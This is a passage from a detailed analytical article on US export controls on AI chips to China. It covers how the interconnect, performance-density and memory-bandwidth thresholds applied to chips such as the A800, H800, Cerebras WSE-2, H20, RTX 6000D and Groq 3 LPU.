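| H100 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| H800 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

The A800 takes at most 11 per cent longer than the A100, and the same time if the software can send one batch of results while calculating the next. The H800 takes 30 to 46 per cent longer than the H100, because it does arithmetic three times as fast as the A800 but its links are no faster. It is still faster than the A100, which needed an export licence.

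These figures probably overstate the loss. In practice, chips calculate more slowly than their rated speeds, which gives the links more time to transfer data. Engineers can also divide a model differently, for example by giving each chip whole layers, so that data crosses a link only between one chip's last layer and the next chip's first. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

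### One chip in place of many

Gupta and Reddie argue more broadly that BIS based its cutoffs on leading GPUs, which combine fast arithmetic, fast memory and fast links. A chip designed for only some kinds of model can do without one of these features and so fall below a cutoff.

Their example is the Cerebras WSE-2, which went on sale in 2021 inside a computer called the CS-2. Chipmakers normally print many copies of a design on a round wafer of silicon and cut them apart. Cerebras cuts the largest possible square from the wafer and uses it whole, wiring together its 84 identical tiles. *Efficient Algorithms for Monte Carlo Particle Transport on AI Accelerator Hardware* (2023) gives the chip's area as 46,225 square millimetres, 56 times that of the A100. The chip has 40 gigabytes of SRAM, a thousand times as much as the A100's largest cache, divided among 850,000 small cores. Gupta and Reddie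 point out that when all the data and computation are on one chip, the speed of its links to other chips hardly matters.

HPCwire's *Cerebras Doubles AI Performance with Second-Gen 7nm Wafer Scale Engine* (2021) lists the CS-2's external connections as 12 lanes of 100-gigabit Ethernet. Together they carry 150 gigabytes per second each way. The rule counted both directions, so the total is 300 gigabytes per second, half the limit.

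The arithmetic speed has to be estimated, because Cerebras had not published the WSE-2's clock speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras Second-Gen Wafer Scale Chip*. *Near-Optimal Wafer-Scale Reduce* (2024) says that each core can read 16 bytes and write 8 in every clock cycle. At about 1 gigahertz, 850,000 such cores would reach the total memory bandwidth of 20 petabytes per second that Cerebras advertises. The same paper says that programs can use about 750,000 of the cores, each doing up to eight 16-bit operations per cycle. At 1 gigahertz that is 6,000 trillion operations per second, and multiplying by 16 bits gives a score of about 96,000. The score exceeds 4,800 at any clock speed above 50 megahertz, so even a large error in the estimate would not change the outcome.

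| | Links, both directions (GB/s) | Arithmetic score | Covered by 3A090 in 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 600 | 4,800 | if it reaches both |
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | no |
| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | no |
| WSE-2 | about 300 | about 96,000 | probably not |

The WSE-2 thus had about 19 times the A100's score and, on these figures, needed no licence for export to China under this entry. Its link speed is uncertain, however, because the Ethernet figure describes the whole computer, while the rule applied to the chip. Cerebras converts the wafer's signals to Ethernet on separate cards, and the wafer might be able to send more than the cards pass on. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* reports that Cerebras's 2026 system reuses the previous wafer, the WSE-3, and doubles the bandwidth off it. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, gives the WSE-3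 the same 150 gigabytes per second each way as the CS-2. If Cerebras doubled that figure, the total in both directions is now 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the old limit, with the same silicon. The WSE-2 may have had similar unused bandwidth, in which case the wording about programming could have brought it under the rule.

The link condition also depended on where one chip ends and the next begins. Each core on the wafer can send and receive 4 bytes per cycle on each of its four sides. A tile in the middle of the wafer has roughly 95 cores along each edge, so it can exchange about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its neighbours. This is five times the limit, but none of it counted because the tiles were all part of one integrated circuit.

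### Language models on the wafer

Gupta and Reddie say that Cerebras designed the WSE-2 explicitly to speed up convolutional networks, and that these make up most of the work on which it rivals a GPU. Convolutional networks suit their argument about links, because training one uses only a small part of the chip's 40 gigabytes of memory. A typical image-recognition network has tens of millions of weights, and common training methods take about 16 bytes per weight because the chip also stores the adjustments it is making. At that rate, a language model with about 2.5 billion weights fills the memory, even before counting the intermediate results for each token.

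For larger models, Cerebras keeps the weights in a separate memory system and sends them to the wafer one layer at a time, a method it calls weight streaming. Link speed then matters again, to a degree that depends on the job. At 150 gigabytes per second, 75 billion 16-bit weights arrive each second, and the wafer does two operations with each weight for every token in the batch. A batch of about 40,000 tokens is enough to keep all its arithmetic units busy. Developers often train large language models on batches of millions of tokens, so slow links need not hold up training much, although the wafer must still hold the intermediate results. Slow links hold up text generation much more, because streaming 70 billion weights takes 0.93 seconds and would have to be repeated for every token.

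Researchers and customers trained language models on these machines. *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) ran all its training and inference experiments on a CS-2 and describes the chip as built to train such models. *DABench-LLM* (2026) tests language models on the CS-2 and other machines. According to Semafor's *US chipmaker and key Abu Dhabi AI partner plots UAE expansion*, the Emirati company G42 trained Jais, an Arabic language model, on a network of Cerebras computers in the United States. Jais came out in August 2023, a few weeks before Gupta and Reddie published their article.

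The chip also has uses outside AI. *Unstructured Hydrodynamics on Spatial Dataflow Architectures* (2026) lists earlier work that used it for seismic processing and molecular simulation. The chip is hard to program mainly because each core can directly access only its own 48 kilobytes of memory, so programmers have to divide every problem into very small pieces.

The wafer's extra memory bandwidth also adds little for convolutional networks, because most of their layers already keep the A100's arithmetic units busy. Dividing the wafer's 6,000 trillion operations per second by its 20 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth gives a ridge point of about 0.3 operations per byte, against about 200 for the A100. The bandwidth helps far more with single-user decode, which is memory-bound on the A100 but would not be on the wafer. SemiAnalysis likewise says that the design suits work with low arithmetic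 intensity, such as decode in small batches. This advantage holds only for a model that fits in the wafer's SRAM, and delays in moving data across the wafer keep real speeds below the calculated ones.

So although the WSE-2 is a poor example of a chip that accelerates only a subset of models, it illustrates a simpler problem with the 2022 rule. When a chip needs a licence only if it reaches two limits, a designer can stay below whichever one sacrifices less performance. Nvidia reduced link speed somewhat and accepted the performance loss in large clusters. Cerebras had put most of the communication inside the chip for engineering reasons before the rule existed.

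### Why BIS dropped the link limit

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was removing "interconnect bandwidth" as a criterion. It cited public comments, recent technical developments and its own analysis of how the first rule had affected national security. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS said it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside. The passage names no products, but the description closely fits the A800 and H800, and the eight-chip estimate supports it. BIS did not mention chips built for particular architectures among its reasons.

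One of BIS's replies to public comments contradicts the change. A commenter asked for a clearer definition of the "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate", and BIS answered that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry, but the new paragraphs don't contain it. The reply may be left over from an earlier draft. Either way, exporters have to follow the control list entry.

Removing the link condition dealt with fast chips that had slow links. But under the 2022 rule, a chip scoring 4,700 also needed no licence, however fast its links were, so a buyer could join many such chips and lose little performance. BIS added performance density to prevent this workaround.

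The change also brought in chips that are awkward to use in clusters. Nvidia's RTX 4090, the games card with a TPP of about 5,285, connects to other chips only through an ordinary PCI Express slot, at about 64 gigabytes per second in both directions. Its slow links kept it well outside 3A090 in 2022, but under the 2023 rule its computing performance alone was enough to cover it. BIS did create a licence exception for chips, such as this one, that their makers neither design nor market for data centres. To use the exception for exports to China, the exporter had to notify BIS first and wait up to 25 days for a review.

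### The wafer under the 2023 limits

Once the link condition was gone, the WSE-2 fell under 3A090.a.1, because its TPP of about 96,000 is twenty times the limit of 4,800. That rule applies at any performance density. The WSE-2's density is about 2.1 (96,000 divided by 46,225 square millimetres), roughly a third of the A100's, because about half of the wafer's silicon is memory.

Its successor, the WSE-3, is just as clearly covered by the controls. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that Cerebras has published a sparse figure for it, 125,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but no dense one. BIS counts the dense rate, which would have to be less than 0.25% of the sparse figure to bring the TPP below 4,800.

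If Cerebras built a much slower wafer, running at just under 50 megahertz, its TPP would be below 4,800 and its density about 0.1, so none of the paragraphs would restrict its sale. Its cores could still read and write SRAM at about 1 petabyte per second in total, over 600 times the A100's memory bandwidth. However, few customers would want to pay for a whole wafer with a twentieth of its normal arithmetic speed.

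Cerebras's investor filings are consistent with the calculation. Constellation Research's *Cerebras Systems preps IPO* noted that the company had obtained a BIS licence to sell CS-2 systems in the United Arab Emirates. Cerebras says in its May 2026 prospectus that the October 2023 rule introduced licence requirements for components of its products in several country groups, including the one the Emirates then belonged to. It held licences to export the CS-2, the CS-3 and the future CS-4 to G42 and to MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, on condition that it and its customers took strict measures against diversion. These licences were very important to the company because it earned most of its 2025 revenue from customers headquartered in the Emirates. In July 2026, BIS moved the country to a more favoured group, though Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that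 only approved organisations there get the easier access to advanced chips.

The licences do not show how BIS would have classified the WSE-2 before the change, because until November 2023 the 3A090 requirement applied to China and not to the Emirates. Gupta and Reddie do not name any Chinese buyer. The wafer may therefore have been a loophole that nobody in China used, whereas Chinese developers bought the A800 and H800 and trained models on them.

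## The limit on arithmetic and chips built for running language models

After the October 2023 revision, the A800 and H800 needed licences for China, so Nvidia designed a replacement, the H20. For the H800, Nvidia had slowed the data links and kept the H100's arithmetic speed. For the H20, it restored the links to 900 gigabytes per second and cut the arithmetic speed by 85 per cent. It also gave the H20 more memory than the H100 and 19 per cent more memory bandwidth. The faster memory did not affect the chip's classification, because neither TPP nor performance density includes memory speed. BIS had revised the rule to catch chips that train models almost as well as the restricted ones, which the H20 does not do, although it is very good at running models.

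### How narrowly the H20 passed

The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 at both 8-bit and 16-bit precision. The Institute for Progress lists its 16-bit speed as 148 trillion operations per second.

Nvidia made the H20 from the H100's die, which measures 814 square millimetres, and switched off many of the arithmetic units. The H20's performance density is therefore 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.91.

| Paragraph of ECCN 3A090 | What it covers | Why the H20 falls outside |
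|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP is less than half the limit |
| 3A090.a.2 | TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | density is about half the limit |
| 3A090.b.1 | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and density from 1.6 up to 5.92 | TPP is 32 too low |
| 3A090.b.2 | TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 up to 5.92 | density is 0.29 too low |

Another 4 trillion 8-bit operations per second, an increase of 1.4 per cent, would have brought the H20 under 3A090.b.1. Its performance density was about 9 per cent below the limit in 3A090.b.2, partly because the idle circuits still count as die area. If Nvidia had left them out and made the die smaller than 740 square millimetres, 3A090.b.2 would have covered a chip with the same performance. Faster memory could not have changed any row of the table, so Nvidia could have doubled the H20's bandwidth to 8 terabytes per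 second and still sold it without a licence under this entry.

Intel planned something very similar. TechNode (2024) reported that the Chinese versions of Intel's Gaudi 3, an AI processor, might need a cut of around 92 per cent in AI performance to meet the TPP limit of 4,800. But Intel rated the full chip at 1,835 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a cut of 84 per cent would have been enough. A cut of 92 per cent gives a TPP of about 2,350, which suggests that Intel, like Nvidia, was aiming for 2,400. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Gaudi 3 is coming to China*, the Chinese versions kept 128 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory running at 3.7 terabytes per second, the same bandwidth as the full chip.

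### Why running models became more important

When BIS wrote these limits, inference was a small part of developing the most advanced models, as the Institute for Progress points out. A developer trained a model, and customers then used it. Since then, inference has become part of the development process.

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 give better answers when they write more intermediate steps, so a developer with more inference capacity can get better answers from the same weights. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, and developers also use models to write synthetic data for training other models. DeepSeek, for instance, trained smaller models on about 800,000 samples, most of them written by its reasoning models.

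The H20 suits this work well. At 5,000 tokens each, those samples would total 4 billion tokens. Ant Group's engineers measured 714 tokens per second on each H20 with DeepSeek-R1, and at that rate 1,000 chips would generate them in about an hour and a half. The real job was larger because DeepSeek kept only the better attempts. But each server can generate its share without waiting for the others, so the work doesn't need the tightly linked cluster that training from scratch does.

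Figures for the overall shift to inference are rough. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated in February 2024 that inference made up 40 per cent of the use of Nvidia's chips, up from 10 per cent six or seven years earlier. The Institute for Progress quotes this estimate along with a forecast that inference would use 4.5 times as much computing as training by 2026. Reasoning models, which came out after Huang's estimate, have probably raised the share.

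### Evidence about training: Hunyuan-Large

The best-known claim that a Chinese company trained a leading model on H20s concerns Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts language model that Tencent released in November 2024. Ritwik Gupta, Leah Walker and Andrew Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, examined its published code in *Whack-a-Chip*. They wanted to know whether code alone could reveal which chips a developer had used, and they ruled out candidates one step at a time:

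- The training scripts use a communication library that works only with Nvidia GPUs.
- They also use a 16-bit number format that Nvidia's GPUs have supported only since the A100's generation.
- They let GPUs in different servers read each other's memory directly, a feature that Nvidia restricts to data-centre products.

This left a few data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards, and the code could not tell them apart. The claim that Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s therefore rests on the company's own description of the project. The Institute for Progress adds that the accompanying instructions cover only fine-tuning, a later stage that adjusts a trained model and usually takes far less computing. Tencent also had other chips, as Gupta, Walker and Reddie found that its researchers had openly reported using A100s and H100s for two image and video models. Tencent very likely fine-tuned Hunyuan-Large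 on H20s and may have done all of the training on them, but nobody outside the company has confirmed that.

Even if it did, the H20 was a slow way to do it. The Institute for Progress puts the training at about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. On 2,700 H20s working at 40 per cent of their rated speed, this takes:

3.5 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2,700 × 148 × 10¹² × 0.4) = 21.9 million seconds, or 253 days

The same number of H100s at the same utilisation would finish in 38 days. *Whack-a-Chip* says that the H20 offers three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its arithmetic speed, which matters most in training, is 15 per cent of the H100's. The paper credits Tencent's success to software methods, such as 16-bit arithmetic and dividing the model's weights and training data structures among many GPUs. These methods make the H20 more useful, but they also work on H100s, so they do not narrow the gap between the two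 chips.

### Evidence about running models

Gupta, Walker and Reddie took the Tencent case as evidence that limits on hardware are futile, whereas the Institute for Progress wanted BIS to tighten them. In April 2025 the institute called on BIS to stop about $16 billion of H20 orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which it estimated at 1.33 million chips at $12,000 each.

The institute's main technical argument was Patel and colleagues' figure that the H20 is 20 per cent faster than the H100, which is believable only for decode with few users. The institute also cited a report that the Ascend 910C, then the newest AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei, had about 60 per cent of the H100's inference performance. Together, the two figures imply that the H20 was twice as fast as the best Chinese alternative of the time, but they may describe different workloads.

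Ant Group's measurements are stronger evidence because its engineers ran a leading model on H20 servers and published the speeds. Chinese demand is further evidence. The institute cites a Reuters report from February 2025 that H20 orders had jumped as Chinese companies adopted DeepSeek's models. There is therefore direct evidence that Chinese companies used H20s to run advanced models, but the only evidence that they trained such models on them from scratch is Tencent's own statement.

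The institute also argued that the orders probably broke an existing rule that bars exports of many chips to China for use in a supercomputer. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can do 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. (A lower figure applies to 64-bit operations.) The institute put each H20 at 74 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so about 2,700 of them would reach the limit, and it estimated they would fit in about 15,300 cubic feet. To stay below the limit, the three buyers would have had to spread their chips across about 494 separate sites.

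The 74 trillion figure is for TF32, a format Nvidia designed for AI that keeps fewer digits than ordinary 32-bit numbers. The H20's rate for ordinary 32-bit numbers is 44 trillion, which raises the threshold to about 4,500 chips and lowers the number of sites to about 290. The argument still holds, since Chinese internet companies were unlikely to build 290 small data centres.

### The April 2025 licence requirement

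Before the institute published its analysis, the US government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that exports of the H20 to China now needed a licence. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* reported that the requirement also applied to AMD's MI308.

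The government notified companies directly instead of amending ECCN 3A090, so the H20 still falls outside every row of the table above. Its stated reason was the risk of use in a supercomputer, although the definition of a supercomputer doesn't mention bandwidth. It most likely chose this reason because the supercomputer rule lets BIS impose a licence requirement on a product by letter, without writing a new regulation.

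Nvidia's disclosure contains no numbers. They came out through Intel, which told its Chinese clients which of its chips would need a licence. investingLive's *Financial Times reports that Intel will need license to export AI chips* (2025) summarises the notice, and TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, gives the same figures. A chip needs a licence if it reaches any one of these:

- 1,400 gigabytes per second of total DRAM bandwidth
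- 1,100 gigabytes per second of input and output bandwidth
- 1,700 gigabytes per second for the two combined

The same three figures appear alongside the TPP and density limits in the text of the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips, which the Senate Banking Committee has published. A second bill, available from the government's govinfo service, also uses them. The bills are official documents, but they are not the letters themselves. Nvidia's wording also fits the figures only loosely, since 1,400 gigabytes per second is about a third of the H20's memory bandwidth and less than the original A100's 1,555.

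Nvidia then designed a chip around the new figures. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expected to Launch RTX PRO 6000 Special Edition* (2025) said the company's next product for China would use GDDR7, the memory used in graphics cards, instead of the high-bandwidth memory originally planned. Nvidia has not published full specifications for the resulting chip, the RTX 6000D, but Tom's Hardware reported a bandwidth of about 1,398 gigabytes per second.

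| Gigabytes per second | Memory | Links, both directions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 limit | 1,400 | 1,100 | 1,700 |
| H20 | 4,000 | 900 | 4,900 |
| RTX 6000D | about 1,398 | about 128 | about 1,526 |

The link figure for the RTX 6000D assumes a standard PCI Express 5.0 connection. By these numbers, its memory bandwidth was 0.14 per cent under the limit. This time the limit did slow inference, as the RTX 6000D would generate text for a single user at about a third of the H20's speed. Tom's Hardware reported weak demand in China, where buyers could get a consumer card on the grey market that was faster at the same work for half the price. China's ban on its largest technology companies buying Nvidia chips, which became public soon afterwards, may have been the bigger reason for the weak demand.

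### Sales after April 2025

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter ending 27 April, and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use (Nvidia, 2025). In the following quarter, it sold no H20s to customers based in China.

The US government soon decided to let sales resume, which Fortune (2025) described as part of a trade truce with China, and from August 2025 it granted licences for some customers. Nvidia says in a filing from May 2026 that officials expected the government to receive at least 15 per cent of the revenue, though they never published a regulation requiring this.

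By then the obstacle to H20 sales was the Chinese government, which publicly questioned whether the chip had built-in vulnerabilities and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 came to only about $50 million, according to a summary of Nvidia's earnings call from the software company VectorShift. In an August 2026 filing, Nvidia told investors that Chinese restrictions had left it unable to sell its H20 inventory. The filing still lists memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth among the parameters of the US controls on China.

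The faster H200, which the United States opened to case-by-case review in January 2026, did better for a time. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes both chips, in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. But in November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping any licensed Hopper data-centre products there (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

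At the start of December 2026, Nvidia still needs a licence to sell the H20 to China and has announced no plans to ship any. Chinese companies keep the H20s they already have. The Institute for Progress estimated that China had about a million before the $16 billion of orders. Engineers were still publishing ways to run new models on them in 2026.

### The case for leaving the H20 uncontrolled

If the limits are meant to slow the training of the most advanced models, the H20 was a success for BIS. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips before the January 2026 change at 23.6 times. This matches the ratio between the TPP of Nvidia's B300, about 56,000, and the H20's 2,368. But the B300 has only twice the H20's memory bandwidth, so the argument doesn't apply to running models, or to the parts of training that consist of running them.

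Nvidia's own argument was about software. A company that has built everything on CUDA, the programming system for Nvidia's chips, can't easily move to Huawei. According to Fortune, Huang has long complained that the controls encourage Chinese alternatives and freeze American companies out. In April 2026 he was still saying that giving up the Chinese market did the United States a disservice, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

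Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument, but the mechanism is believable, and in early 2025 Chinese companies were clearly willing to keep buying. The Institute for Progress replied that these companies had little choice, because it thought Huawei had enough stockpiled parts for only about a million Ascend 910Cs. It also argued that Nvidia could sell all its chips outside China, so each H20 for China took factory capacity away from American buyers. The point about capacity was fair for future production but not for chips that Nvidia had already built, as the $4.5 billion charge made clear. Nvidia's argument also weakened once Beijing had decided to reduce its dependence on American chips, because permission from Washington then did little to keep Chinese buyers on CUDA.

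A different objection is that limits on individual chips matter less than how many a country can buy. TechRadar's *Nvidia will sell a special version of its most powerful GPU* makes this point about the RTX 6000D, saying that Chinese cloud companies can link large numbers of weaker chips. For example, the institute compared chip counts when it called the order of 1.33 million H20s over six times the size of Colossus, the cluster of about 200,000 GPUs that Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Memphis. By rated arithmetic speed, the order was worth about 199,000 H100s, so it roughly equalled Colossus. By memory bandwidth, it was worth about 1.6 million H100s, or eight times Colossus.

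Making up for the H20's slower arithmetic with more chips is expensive in training, however. Matching the arithmetic of one H100 takes 6.7 H20s, which would cost about $80,000 and draw up to 2.7 kilowatts, compared with 0.7 for the H100. The buyer also has to link many more chips together, which wastes some of their speed. Decode with few users requires no extra chips, because one H20 already does the work of one H100. Chinese developers evidently did not regard the H20 as a full replacement for the chips they had lost. In a 2024 interview cited by the Institute for Progress, when the H20 was on sale in China without a licence, DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

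## The limit on memory bandwidth and chips that keep a model in on-chip memory

The H20 originally needed no licence because ECCN 3A090 leaves out memory bandwidth. In January 2026, BIS set a limit on memory bandwidth, but only to decide which licence applications for China get a case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial. The limit covers DRAM, the separate memory chips that GPUs rely on. Two months later, Nvidia unveiled the Groq 3 LPU, an inference chip that keeps a model's weights in SRAM on the processor and reads them about 31 times as fast as an H200 reads its DRAM. The LPU still appears to need a licence for China because of its arithmetic speed, but almost none of its memory bandwidth counts towards the limit.

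### The two limits

To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security names the H200 and the MI325X as examples without giving their specifications, so the figures below come from the manufacturers.

| | TPP | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 limit | 21,000 | 6,500 | |
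| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | yes |
| Nvidia B300 | about 56,000 | 8,000 | no |

AMD's MI325X is less than 1 per cent below the arithmetic limit and 8 per cent below the memory limit, while the H200 is about a quarter below both. BIS does not explain its figures, but it probably set them to fit the MI325X. A chip just under the memory limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second could write the 70-billion-weight model's answers about 35 per cent faster than the H200 for a single user.

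The B300 would fail on arithmetic performance alone. The memory limit affects chips with moderate arithmetic performance and very fast memory, such as a version of the H200 with 8,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. It has no effect on a chip whose TPP is too low to need a licence.

### What counts as DRAM bandwidth

BIS counts the memory bandwidth "between the IC and dynamic random access memory (DRAM) ICs", where an IC is an integrated circuit, or chip. The measure covers both HBM inside the processor's package and graphics memory outside it.

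A processor can also reach DRAM remotely, over links like those that connect it to other processors. BIS lets the applicant leave this traffic out of the DRAM figure if the "interconnect bandwidth" figure includes it. But the January rule sets no maximum for interconnect bandwidth, which applicants only have to report. In principle, a designer could move the DRAM into a separate memory unit and read it over links without using any of the 6,500 gigabytes per second allowed for DRAM. It is hard, though, to build links with that much total bandwidth. The Groq chip's 96 links together carry only about 2,700 gigabytes per second, counting both directions.

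Traffic to SRAM on the processor's own die does not count towards DRAM bandwidth, because SRAM is not DRAM, or towards interconnect bandwidth, because the data never leaves the chip. Traffic to SRAM on a second chip in the same package would not count either, since BIS excludes connections within a package from interconnect bandwidth.

This omission is reasonable for GPUs, because their SRAM is far too small to hold a language model's weights. But a chip that stores the weights in SRAM doesn't depend on DRAM speed.

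### How the Groq 3 LPU works

Jonathan Ross, a former Google engineer, founded the American company Groq in 2016. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired most of its staff. Nvidia sells Groq language processing units (LPUs) in a rack of 256 chips called the LPX. According to Nvidia, each chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second.

A GPU works out much of its schedule as it runs, and the time it takes to fetch data varies. The LPU leaves scheduling to the compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* (2026) explains that the compiler divides the model into stages and assigns each stage to a group of chips, which hold its weights in their SRAM. The compiler also plans every calculation and transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle. When the system generates a token,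 the weights stay in place and only the intermediate results pass from one group to the next.

### The LPU's score

NVIDIA gives the arithmetic speed of the whole rack as 315 petaflops, or 315,000 trillion operations per second. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), a report on a talk by the chip's engineers, confirms that this is an 8-bit rate. The TPP of one chip is therefore:

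315,000 ÷ 256 = 1,230 trillion operations per second

1,230 × 8 = about 9,840

Nvidia's rounded figure for a tray of eight chips gives 9,600. Either result is about twice the 4,800 at which paragraph 3A090.a.1 applies, so exporting the chip to China appears to require a licence. Nvidia describes the arithmetic units as dense, so the figure probably doesn't need to be halved, as a sparse rate would. Even if it were, the chip would probably still need a licence, because half of 9,600 is 4,800 and the paragraph covers chips at or above that number.

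A TPP of about 9,800 is less than half the January limit of 21,000. The LPU's DRAM bandwidth is harder to work out. The chip has no HBM, but the rack contains 12 terabytes of DDR5, the ordinary DRAM used in servers. According to Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, each LPU reaches this memory through a single 100-gigabit link to an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. The FPGA has its own DDR5 and also connects the LPU to the server's main processor.

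The DDR5 is therefore remote memory, and its traffic most likely belongs in the interconnect figure, which would leave the LPU with a DRAM bandwidth of zero. If BIS counted the FPGA link as DRAM bandwidth, it would add 25 gigabytes per second in both directions, or 0.4 per cent of the limit. Even counting all 96 of the chip's links would give about 2,700 gigabytes per second. The LPU is below the memory limit on any of these readings, although its SRAM bandwidth is 23 times the limit for DRAM.

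Patel and colleagues report that Groq planned to bond DRAM directly onto the processor in the next major version of its chip, with only slightly less bandwidth than SRAM. BIS would count that DRAM, so the newer chip could exceed the memory limit even though its memory would be slightly slower.

Cerebras's wafer-sized chip, the WSE-2, also keeps weights in SRAM, but its TPP of about 96,000 is too high for case-by-case review. Eighty LPUs match its 40 gigabytes of SRAM and together have about eight times its arithmetic speed. BIS scores chips individually, however, and each LPU is below the January limits.

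### Whether the LPU qualifies for case-by-case review

In the summary of the January rule, BIS says that the chips must be commercially available in the United States "at the time of publication of this rule", which was 15 January 2026. By that wording, Nvidia's LPU does not meet the condition, because Nvidia only announced it on 16 March. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that day that shipments would begin in about the third quarter, according to Asia Business Daily's *Jensen Huang* (2026). In August, Nvidia announced full production and named Nebius as the first cloud company to deploy the rack, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production*.

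However, the text that BIS added to the regulations does not include the date. It requires an applicant to state how many units it has shipped to American customers, and those shipments set a ceiling on exports to China. The product must therefore have sold in the United States, but not by any particular day. On this reading, the LPU could qualify once American deliveries had begun. Nvidia could reasonably argue for this reading because exporters have to follow the regulations, and the summary only describes them. BIS could reply that the summary shows what it intended, or it could avoid the argument by reviewing the application and refusing it.

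The LPU may meet one of the other conditions, that exports must not divert factory capacity from American users, more easily than the H200. Samsung makes the LPU on a process that, according to Patel and colleagues, does not have the capacity shortage of the leading Taiwanese process. The chip also uses no HBM, which is scarce too. Nvidia would still have to meet the remaining conditions and ship the LPUs from the United States.

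### What the design costs

One LPU can hold only a small piece of a large model. At 8 bits, the 70-billion-weight model needs:

70 ÷ 0.5 = 140 chips

A single H20 can hold the same model in its HBM. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* notes that even the whole rack's 128 gigabytes of SRAM is less than the memory of one mainstream AI GPU.

For this price, the buyer gets very fast answers. An LPU can read all of its SRAM in 3.3 microseconds, so if the 140 chips read one after another, they take 0.47 milliseconds per token. Passing the results along adds about 0.05 milliseconds, using the 350-nanosecond delay between chips that Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports. A single user would therefore get roughly 1,900 tokens per second, compared with 57 on an H20. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens would finish in about 5 seconds instead of nearly 3 minutes.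 Several chips can also work on the same layer at once, which would be faster still.

The first outside measurement, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is in the same range. The firm ran Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights, on 100,000 tokens of context. According to Tom's Hardware, the LPX produced 3,431 tokens per second and the next-fastest public service produced 870. The comparison favours Nvidia, though, because the LPX was running on a private service that handled one request at a time, while the competing services were shared with other customers. The model is also small enough for about 62 LPUs to hold its weights, and Nvidia did not present results for the much larger models that it says the rack is for.

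Larger models need far more chips. StorageReview estimates that the 669 billion weights in DeepSeek-R1's feed-forward layers, which are most of the model, would need roughly five racks. These layers are the large weight matrices that follow each attention step, and they contain the model's experts. At one byte per weight, they would need 1,339 chips, slightly more than five racks. By contrast, eight H20s have enough memory for the entire model.

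Long conversations are an even bigger problem. With the 70-billion-weight model loaded, a full rack has 58 gigabytes of SRAM left for the key-value cache, enough for 88 conversations of 4,000 tokens, compared with 39 on a single H20. At 100,000 tokens each, the rack has room for only three. The DDR5 could hold many more, but its 256 links can deliver only 3,200 gigabytes per second combined, less than the memory bandwidth of one H20.

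### Why Nvidia pairs the LPU with GPUs

Nvidia gives prefill to its Rubin GPUs because processing a long prompt takes a great deal of arithmetic and memory. Together, the 140 LPUs have plenty of arithmetic speed, about as much as 87 H100s, but much less room for the key-value cache that prefill creates. A few GPUs can do the same work and have ample HBM to store the cache.

The two kinds of chip then share decode. For each layer of the model, a GPU performs the attention step, which needs the key-value cache, and sends a small intermediate result to the LPUs. The LPUs apply the feed-forward weights and send their result back to the GPU. These weights make up 95 to 99 per cent of each of the seven open models that StorageReview examined. Their size stays the same however long the conversation gets, so they suit a chip with a small, fixed amount of memory.

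The LPUs can also run a small model that drafts the next few tokens for the GPUs to check, which is a form of speculative decoding.

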